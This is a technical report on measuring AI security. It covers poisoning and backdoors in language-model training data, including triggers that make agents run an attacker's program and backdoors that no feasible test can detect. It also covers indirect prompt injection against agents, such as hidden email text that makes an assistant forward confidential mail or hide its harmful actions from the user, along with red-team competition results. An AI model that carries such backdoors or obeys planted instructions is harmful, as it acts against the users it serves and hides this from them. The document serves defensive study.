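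Money would be the easiest unit to compare with an attacker's likely gain, but few testers record it. Jain and colleagues did not log what their models cost to run, but they logged about 104 hours of running time for 108 successes, or roughly one success per hour. Cost also limits what testers can find out. Franco abandoned one series of attacks on Fable 5.1 because of the expense. A practical compromise is to report the share of goals that attackers reach within a stated number of hours, queries or pounds, and to describe the attackers' experience and tools.

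## Integrity of training data

Integrity of training data can mean that the data has not changed since it was recorded, or that it was free of hostile content when it was recorded.

Training data can have integrity in two senses: it is unchanged since it was collected, or it is free of hostile content. Digital fingerprints and signatures can verify only the first. Suppose a company downloads ten million web pages, computes a fingerprint of each one on arrival and signs the complete list. If an attacker wrote one of those pages to train a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in its input, every fingerprint will still match a year later, and the model will be trained on the poisoned page.

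*AI Data Security* defines data integrity as covering both how far people can trust data based on its origin and history and, for data in transit, whether anyone has changed it unexpectedly. The US National Security Agency issued this guidance in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cyber-defence agency CISA and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

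The fingerprint in the example is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file of any size. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so a match shows the file has not changed. A digital signature also shows who approved the file, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it, while anyone can check it. Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and whether it has changed since. The NSA guidance recommends keeping this record in a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not remove them.

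An owner can express these checks as a figure, such as the share of items with a valid hash or a known source. The company in the example would score 100% on both, so such figures do not measure whether the data is hostile. Signed labels on photographs and videos have the same limit. According to the guidance, they help people judge whether content is authentic but cannot prove on their own that it is true.

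Provenance is more useful after someone discovers an attack. If the company learns that one page is poisoned, it can find and remove everything from the same source, then retrain the model. It can also limit in advance how much any one source contributes. The guidance suggests, for example, accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites.

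It is hard to tell even whether pages crawled from the open web have been changed, because no trusted original exists to compare them with. The guidance advises organisations that cannot vet such data to avoid it until better trust infrastructure exists. Most of today's language models could not have been built under that rule. The guidance also advises buyers to ask suppliers for a formal certificate that their data and models contain no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier that has never checked for poisoned data could truthfully sign it.

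### Three measures of poisoning

For language models, a poisoning budget stated as a share of the training set can refer to documents or to tokens, the words and word fragments the model processes. A backdoor test should measure at least how often the planted behaviour appears when the trigger is present and how much accuracy the model loses on ordinary inputs.

Suppose a poisoned email assistant sends mail to an outside address for 900 of 1,000 test emails containing the trigger phrase, while a clean version does so for 3. The attack success rate is 90%, almost all of it due to the poisoning. Accuracy on ordinary emails falls from 95.0% to 94.9%, a change too small for the owner to notice. A third measure uses phrases that resemble the trigger. If changing one word of the phrase stops the behaviour for 980 of 1,000 emails, users are unlikely to set it off by accident and discover the poisoning.

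According to a rule of thumb in the NSA guidance, abrupt, dramatic changes in a model's performance suggest an attack rather than gradual ageing. This may work for crude poisoning, but a good backdoor causes no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so a fixed share means more poisoned documents, which made poisoning seem less practical as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

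The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained every combination three times.

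Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. This behaviour does little harm, but it is easy to measure in a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. The measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant that the output had visibly turned into nonsense.

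With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at similar points in training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

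One plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does not teach the model to respond differently to the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

The pattern held for other behaviours and at a later stage of training. A 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the attack's success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained the finished model further on a small dataset) to answer harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed.

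These results weaken the case for one recommendation in the NSA guidance, published five months earlier, which is to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model forgets them. Mixing in more clean data had little effect in these experiments. Training on clean data alone after the poison did slowly weaken the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been spread through the earlier training.

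Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor, but they showed this only for one simple behaviour and in models of up to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they left open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

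### Safety limits stated as percentages

Suppose a developer promises that unverified sources will supply at most 0.001% of its training tokens. The poisoned documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so the promise would allow about one such document for every 168 million training tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents allowed by a 0.001% limit |
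|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

For the smallest model, the limit allows fewer poisoned documents than the 100 that failed, but for the largest it allows six times the number that worked. On a training set of 15 trillion tokens, it would allow about 89,000. The same percentage therefore protects less as the training set grows, and a developer could meet the limit more easily just by adding data.

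A limit on the number of items avoids this problem. In the email assistant example at the start of this report, one person wrote 100 of the 100,000 training emails. If the company doubles its archive, that person's share falls by half, but the attack may work just as well. A rule that no outsider may contribute more than 20 emails would mean the same thing however large the archive grew. The company would need to know who really wrote each email, though, because someone with ten false identities could contribute 200.

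### From the web into a training set

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that an outsider could cheaply poison well-known datasets. Some image collections were lists of web addresses, and many of the domains had expired. Anyone who bought those domains could control what later users of the list downloaded. According to the NSA guidance, effective poisoning would often cost about $1,000, and in some cases only $60. Because Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, an attacker could also make malicious edits just before a snapshot, leaving volunteers no time to undo them. This could affect up to an estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia.

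Hashes can stop the attack that uses expired domains. If the list includes a hash of each original image, the user can discard any image that no longer matches, though this also removes images that changed for harmless reasons. For Wikipedia, the guidance recommends taking snapshots in random order or freezing edits long enough for review.

Training sets for language models have also changed. In 2023, poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would have affected about 0.27% of the tokens in Dolma, an open training set. In Dolma 3, a recent successor, all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents. The same attack would now poison a much smaller share of the data. However, 6.5% of several million articles is still hundreds of thousands of documents, and the 2025 experiment suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

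Most of the text in current training sets comes from ordinary websites, and many of these let visitors post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted by an attacker would end up in a training set. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies, and ran the result through the software that prepares Dolma 3. They found comments on 3.4% of pages, the step that extracts text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

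0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set has to try to post on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues put the range at 100,000 to a million and consider this feasible with automated posting. Their figure is for randomly chosen pages, most of which have no comments. An attacker who targeted only crawled pages with comments, and succeeded in posting on every one, would need about 6,300 pages.

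Neither number shows that 250 such comments would produce a backdoor. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while each poisoned document in the 2025 experiment contained at least 400 random tokens. Gibberish is also more likely than ordinary prose to be removed during processing. When a model rewrote the text, as some developers now do to improve their data, it removed the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of false claims. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so they did not test how many comments moderators or spam filters would block.

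Filters mainly increase the number of poisoned documents an attacker has to place. If a filter removes 99% of them and the attacker needs 250 to get through, the attacker has to place 25,000. That may deter an individual with a few accounts, but perhaps not someone with a network of automated ones.

### Backdoors that survive later training

After pretraining, the first stage of training, developers use post-training to teach a model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Post-training data is usually private and carefully chosen, so developers might hope that this stage removes any harmful behavior the model learned from web data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that type commands on a user's computer.

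Researchers trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then put them through three stages of clean post-training. The poisoned data was meant to make the models respond to a trigger with a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker has to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. A user at that company might include such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not need any access to the machine. The table shows the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

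| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes sense for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, but it also makes the success rates look high. If the attempts are independent, a 92.7% success rate within 32 attempts implies only that a single attempt succeeds at least about 8% of the time on average.

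Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, and poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses when the trigger was absent. Poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose led to the 92.7% success rate, while those that imitated conversations with an agent led to only 3.2%. The prose documents are also harder to filter out because they have no distinctive format.

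These backdoors took far more than 250 poisoned documents. A share of 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the success rate of the largest model was 1.4%, compared with 20.0% in a matching run with the full amount. The 1.4% is imprecise because Hu and colleagues trained only one model at the lower amount. But ten times as many documents as in the 2025 experiment produced a much weaker effect, which suggests that the number needed depends heavily on the behaviour, the trigger and the later training. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their experiment cannot show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters more.

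Larger models were more vulnerable in this study, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite after post-training. They planted a preference for one brand over another, without a trigger, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% poison, the preference after pretraining was similar at all sizes, 18 to 21 percentage points above a clean model. After post-training, it was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. The two studies may differ because clean conversations can correct a general opinion but not a backdoor, since they never contain the trigger. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of poison on the same models.

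### Certificates by partition

Some defences come with a proof that a limited number of poisoned training items cannot change a particular answer, much as smoothing certificates do for limited changes to an input. Levine and Feizi introduced the basic method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). It divides the training data into separate slices, trains a sub-model on each slice alone, and takes a vote among the sub-models.

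Suppose 50 sub-models classify an image, and 40 vote for "cat" and 10 for "dog". An attacker who inserts or removes one training item affects one slice, and so at most one sub-model. In the worst case that sub-model switches from "cat" to "dog", and the lead of 30 votes shrinks by two. After r such changes the lead is at least

40 − 10 − 2r = 30 − 2r.

With 14 changes, "cat" still leads by at least two votes. With 15, the vote could be tied at 25 each, so the guarantee covers only up to 14 changes. It holds regardless of the attacker's skill or what the poisoned items contain.

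The proof requires that each item's slice depend only on the item itself, for example on its hash. If the owner cut a list into 50 equal parts, one insertion at the top could shift items across every boundary and affect all the sub-models. Altering an item counts as a removal and an insertion, which may affect two slices, so the same vote guarantees the answer against only seven alterations.

The NSA guidance also recommends combining several models because poisoned data may affect only some of them. This is not guaranteed unless the models train on separate slices of the data, since models trained on the same data can all learn the same backdoor.

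Accuracy suffers because each sub-model is trained on so little data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's 50 sub-models had 1,000 training images each and together classified about 70% of test images correctly, compared with about 95% for an ordinary model. At least half of the test images had a guarantee against nine inserted or removed training items. With 250 sub-models, accuracy fell to about 56%, and half of the images had a guarantee against only five items, because the weaker sub-models' predictions matched less often.

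The method scales poorly to language models. A guarantee against 250 documents requires a lead of at least 501 votes, and therefore at least 501 sub-models. If the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the 2025 experiment were split among 501 sub-models, each would get about 520 million, enough for some 26 million parameters at the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Each guarantee would also cover only one vote, while a written answer involves hundreds of word choices. Partition certificates are more practical for classifiers that do well with little data, such as a spam filter built on an existing model that the owner trusts.

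### The TrojAI programme

Owners who obtain a model from someone else often cannot inspect its training data, so they have to look for backdoors (also called trojans) in the model itself. The largest public test of methods for doing this was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2020. In each round, research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on a secret collection of clean and tampered models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports the results.

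The detectors used two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters. It is fast, but it became much less effective on large models, where a backdoor alters only a tiny part of the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model give a particular answer. It needs much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

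The main score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In a round on language models, four teams' detectors scored 1. The evaluators then tested them on 12 models with weaker backdoors, which responded to the trigger less often than the 95% the round had required. The scores varied widely, and the lowest was about the same as guessing.

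Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and the same change did little harm in an earlier round on question answering, where the median drop was less than 0.05. But attackers choose how reliable to make a backdoor, and one that works a third of the time may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

Detectors also transferred poorly. Across three rounds on image classification, some detectors that did well on models from their own round did badly on models from the other rounds, although at least one team's later entries worked more broadly. Moving from images to language took substantial new work. Reese and colleagues describe the older detection methods as obsolete for today's largest language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase.

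Clean models also complicate trojan detection. Some learn shortcuts from untampered data, such as treating grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit these "natural trojans" much like planted ones. A detector that flags such a model has found a real weakness, but no evidence of tampering. Provenance can make detection easier, because if an owner knows that a model is a modified version of a trusted one, the detector can examine only what changed.

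Removing a backdoor was harder than finding one. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of successful attacks it eliminated by the share of the model's ordinary ability it preserved. A repair that eliminated 80% of successful attacks and preserved 90% of the model's ability would score 0.72. By the end of 2024, the best entry on the leaderboard for language models had reached only 0.52.

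### Mystery shopping for backdoors

Backdoors are easier to detect when the tester knows what the clean model should look like. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner et al., 2025) describes a consumer-protection authority that poses as a customer. The authority sends a company a dataset and exact training instructions, then checks the returned model for a backdoor. It cannot simply train the same model itself and compare hashes, because small numerical differences between runs make every model slightly different. A dishonest company could use this variation to hide a backdoor.

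The authority therefore trains a pool of its own models, usually 14 clean and 14 poisoned. It measures how much the suspect model's answers differ from those of the clean models, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold calibrated on the pool. The backdoors in the study were semantic, meaning that the trigger was a whole category of ordinary images, so there was no small pattern for trigger inversion to find. For example, a model that sorts pictures of animals and vehicles might label all fruit as "horse".

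The study reports Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. The method scored 1 on several pools, but with only 28 models, a perfect score is compatible with a true J of 0.80. Berta and colleagues had also compared 100 combinations of settings on some of the same pools, which makes high scores more likely. Their preferred settings later scored 1 on two other types of network, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

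In a harder test, some of the backdoored models came from a company that knew the detection method and trained them to imitate clean models. J was 0.68 with a small pool and 0.72 with a pool of 180 models. The latter corresponds to classifying about 86% of the test models correctly. Two existing detectors scored between −0.04 and 0.08 on the same test, and a third scored 0.28.

The method takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model, although the authority can reuse its pool as long as the task stays secret. It cannot test a model trained on a company's private data, because the authority would need that data to build the pool. It may also flag a company that merely saved money by training for less time than agreed. A company that is honest with one customer may still cheat another.

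### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Better detectors cannot catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no tester with realistic computing power can detect.

One backdoor construction works for any classifier, as long as the tester can only send inputs to the model. The trainer adds a hidden step that reads insignificant details of the input, such as the last digits of its pixel values, as a message and a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ, so the proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of today's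 internet security does. A tester who can read the model's weights might notice the extra step.

Another construction cannot be detected even by a tester who sees all the weights and the training data, but this has been proven only for certain simple kinds of model. In the main example, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The trainer draws these numbers from a doctored source but otherwise trains honestly. To tell the doctored numbers from fair ones, a tester would have to solve a problem closely related to those behind some modern encryption, which experts believe is infeasible. A clean dataset offers no protection because the attack does not alter the data.

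The theorem assumes that the attacker controls the whole training process, so it does not cover an outsider who slips pages into a web crawl. Nobody has proved the stronger result for large language models, and real attackers may settle for backdoors that are easier to find. The proof does rule out a general test that could certify that an arbitrary model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoors. Buyers can demand evidence about how the supplier trained the model, including where the random numbers used in training came from. They can also try to neutralise a backdoor without finding it, which Reese and colleagues consider promising because of later work by Goldwasser.

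### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose a company screens 1,000 models from a public library, of which 10 contain planted backdoors. Its detector catches 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 tampered models and, on average, 49.5 of the 990 clean ones. The share of alarms that are real is

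9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%.

Against deceptive companies, the mystery-shopping method achieved about 86% detection and 14% false alarms, if the errors are evenly split. At that accuracy, only 6% of alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms raises this share far more than catching every tampered model. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would increase the share from 15% to 17%, while reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would increase it to about 65%.

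A second detector with the same error rates would also help, if the two erred independently. It would confirm about 8 of the 9 real alarms and only 2 or 3 of the false ones, so about 77% of the confirmed alarms would be real. But a clean model with a natural trojan may well set off both detectors, in which case many of the false alarms would remain.

Of the roughly 941 models that the first detector clears, one contains a backdoor, so a model that passes has a risk of about 0.1%, compared with 1% for a model chosen at random. This holds only if the planted backdoors resemble those used to measure the 90% detection rate. If an attacker uses a new kind of backdoor that the detector flags no more often than it flags clean models, the risk for a model that passes is still 1%.

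## Integrity of the data a model reads in use

An agent trained on clean data can still be attacked through what it reads in use. Web pages, emails, files and search results all reach the model as text, and any of them may come from an attacker. The security goal is that outside content may inform an agent's work but must not redirect it. For example, a travel-booking agent may use a notice on a hotel's website that the pool is closed in May, but text on the site must not cause the agent to book the most expensive suite and hide the price from the user.

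### When an outsider's request is legitimate

A test of this goal should not count a failure every time an agent follows an instruction it found in outside content, because the user may want that instruction followed. For example, if a user asks an assistant to deal with the morning's email and the user's accountant has written "please send me the March invoice", the user wants the assistant to send the invoice.

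The test must therefore depend on what the user delegated. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email, apparently from a vendor, has invisible white text telling the assistant to forward messages containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. The user's request covers replying to the vendor about a meeting but not forwarding anyone's mail.

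A list of permitted types of action would stop that attack but miss subtler ones. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe such a scenario in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* A user asks for urgent emails, and text planted in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Email assistants routinely mark messages as read, and the action is harmful here only because of the message it hides.

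A workable definition is that an agent keeps its integrity if, for every action that matters, the user either asked for it or would accept it as part of the task on learning who had asked for it. In some cases, the agent cannot tell whether an action meets this definition. If a thief uses the accountant's hacked account to request the invoice, the request looks genuine, and a careful human secretary might also send the invoice.

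Testers mostly avoid borderline cases by choosing target actions that no user could want, as Dziemian and colleagues did. This makes success easy to judge, but an assistant that ignored every request in every email would get a perfect score, so an owner also needs a second test with legitimate requests. Suppose assistant A carries out 190 of 200 legitimate requests and 10 of 200 malicious ones, while assistant B carries out 120 legitimate requests and 2 malicious ones. B is hijacked one-fifth as often as A, but it leaves 80 legitimate requests undone, compared with 10 for A.

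### False facts in retrieved documents

Many systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and giving the model the passages that match best. An attacker who can add to the collection may plant a false fact, for example that a shop accepts returns for 90 days instead of 30. A model that repeats the claim is using the document as intended. Training the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text does not prevent this error, because the document contains a false claim rather than an instruction.

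The natural measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions to which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. It is the product of the rate at which the search returns the planted passage and the rate at which the model then gives the attacker's answer. Suppose the search returns the passage for 80 of 100 questions, and the model gives the attacker's answer for 60 of those 80. The attack success rate is 60%, and the owner can use the two underlying rates, 80% and 75%, to decide whether to work on the search or the model. The tester also needs to know how often the system gave the same wrong answer before the attack, and whether its answers to other questions got worse.

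In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five passages per targeted question in collections of millions and reached a success rate of about 90%. As with training data, the share of poisoned text was almost useless as a measure of the danger, because the passages only had to outrank the genuine ones for one question.

Voting can limit the damage, as it does with partitioned training data. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers. If eight of ten passages support the right answer and two support a wrong one, the right answer is safe against two planted passages, whatever they contain. The method fails when only one document holds the answer, as is normal for a company's returns policy. In that case, the owner has to control who can edit the document.

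### Measuring planted instructions

For planted instructions, the measure is again the share of attack goals reached. A program can often check this reliably from the tools the agent used and the inputs it gave them. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, adds two measures of usefulness. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task without any side effects from the attack.

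Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks when it is not under attack. In 200 attacked runs, the attacker achieves its goal in 20, the agent completes the user's task cleanly in 120, and neither happens in the other 60. The attack success rate is 10% and utility under attack is 60%. Most of the runs that fail the user, 60 of 80, are ones in which the attacker also fails.

A defence that stops the agent at the first suspicious sentence can reduce attack success to zero, but it also lets an attacker halt the agent's work by planting such a sentence. A rival could put one on a product page to keep shopping agents from finishing their comparisons.

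### The US hijacking tests of January 2025

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. "Agent hijacking" was the institute's term for indirect prompt injection against agents. The institute ran the AgentDojo benchmark on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model. The benchmark's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model, and the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

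Separately, trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of succeeding on each independent try, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once, so in some cases the attack must have failed on nearly every try.

The institute also recommended reporting results for each attack goal, because an average gives a harmless unwanted email the same weight as the theft of a database. It added goals of its own, including running a program from the attacker's server on the user's machine and sending personalised phishing emails.

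### The competition of 2025

Two public competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, provide far more data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, for a share of $171,800 in prizes. They caused more than 62,000 policy violations, and every model failed in every type of scenario it was tested in.

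| Type of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of confidentiality | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Conflicting objective | 7.0% | none tested |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks worked nearly five times as often as direct attacks, in which the participant wrote to the agent as its user. One likely reason is that developers had spent years training models to resist attacks from users and much less time training them to resist attacks in documents. But participants chose what to attack and how, so differences in scenarios and skill may explain part of the gap.

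The percentages are shares of user sessions, and a session could include many attempts. The rate over all sessions was 12.7%, whereas dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%.

### The competition of 2026

Dziemian and colleagues report the second competition, which tested only indirect injection. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to perform the harmful action, and nearly all of the 41 scenarios added the condition that its final reply to the user not reveal the action. Users rarely read an agent's full log of actions, so a concealed attack may go unnoticed until the damage appears.

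An attack counted as successful only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that its final reply concealed this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest of the 13 models, took the action in about 16% of attacks and concealed it in about 53% of those, for an overall success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest, had an overall rate of 0.5% and concealed the action in 24% of the cases where it took it, so it took the action in roughly 2% of attacks. The action rates are more useful than the overall rates to an owner who cares more about stolen files than about hidden theft.

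The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts. After seeing the agent's responses, they chose 67,634 entries to submit for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. The first rate is lower because it includes all the trial and error, including visible failures that participants mostly did not submit. Neither rate is the probability that a real attacker's email will work.

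Per attempt, the rates were 3.4% in 2025 and 3.2% in 2026. The 12.7% figure for 2025 uses a different denominator, so comparing it with the 3.2% makes agents look four times as secure after a year, when they may not have improved. Even the per-attempt comparison says little, because the first competition mixed direct and indirect attacks, the second required concealment, and the models and scenarios were different.

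Rates per attempt also do not show in how many scenarios an attack eventually succeeded. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the final results, or 35%. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

| Setting | Success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Calling tools such as email or shopping functions | 4.82% |
| Operating a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 3.13% |
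| Writing code | 2.51% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were most vulnerable when operating a computer, while most other models were most vulnerable when calling tools. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it called tools. For Opus 4.5, the rate when operating a computer was 1.1%. General ability explained little of the difference between models. Gemini and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time overall on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi K2.

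Dziemian and colleagues go too far in describing their rates as an upper bound on the vulnerability of agents in a single turn. Their reason is that participants saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker who sends an email blind knows much less. But the rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. The best attackers may do much better than the average even with less information.

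The organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models to see how far they transferred. Success ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. Transfer again depended on which model an attack had originally worked on. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Opus succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had worked on Qwen succeeded against Opus. One family of nearly identical texts, which presented the task as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

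### Four Claude models under adaptive attack

Anthropic publishes prompt injection results in its system cards, the documents that developers issue with new models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its 2025 competition. Anthropic's card has one chart for indirect attacks alone and another that adds direct attacks and jailbreaks, which raised the rates. The Decoder calls the attacks only "prompt injection", so its figures may be from the combined chart.

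The same card reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Given 200 attempts, Shade succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 10% of coding scenarios. Both 63% and 10% are therefore accurate failure rates to quote from this card, and the lower figure comes from the test with more attempts.

The next table shows later models' results on the tests in coding and computer use (operating a screen). All the figures are for models without additional safeguards. The models used extended thinking, in which they write out their reasoning before acting, except perhaps in the coding result for Opus 4.6. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the Opus 4.6 figures in February 2026, and the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.

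| Model | Coding, per attempt | Coding, scenarios broken in 200 attempts | Computer use, per attempt | Computer use, scenarios broken in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.0% | 57.5% | 7.1% | 50% |
| Opus 5 | 0.6% | 32.5% | 0.5% | 7.1% |

A change in the attacker is at least as likely as a change in Claude to explain why its resistance in coding appears to be lost and then partly recovered down the table. After Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in computer use, Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger attacks, and a later model then faced a harder test than an earlier one.

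Comparisons within one card are more reliable, but they can still mislead. Before attacking Opus 5 in the coding test, Shade had trained on "a previous set of models", which Anthropic does not name. If that set included Opus 4.8, the attacks were tailored to Opus 4.8 and only transferred to Opus 5, which could exaggerate the improvement. In computer use, Shade trained directly on the test cases, and the attack success rate still fell by about as much, from 7.1% to 0.5% per attempt, so most of the gain is probably real.

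The distribution of successful attacks also matters in computer use, where there are only 14 scenarios. About 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. If the same number of successes had been spread evenly, 200 attempts at each scenario would have broken about nine of the 14. Opus 5 is therefore patchy in the sense used earlier for jailbreaks. Fourteen scenarios are too few to tell how common such weaknesses are in real work.

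### Safeguards and the browser results

The safeguards that developers put around a model can change a result more than the choice of model does. In Anthropic's products, programs called probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that can block a dangerous action before it is carried out. For the browser test in the Opus 5 card, professional testers wrote attacks for 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The results below are for models with extended thinking.

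| Model | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, auto mode | Scenarios, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

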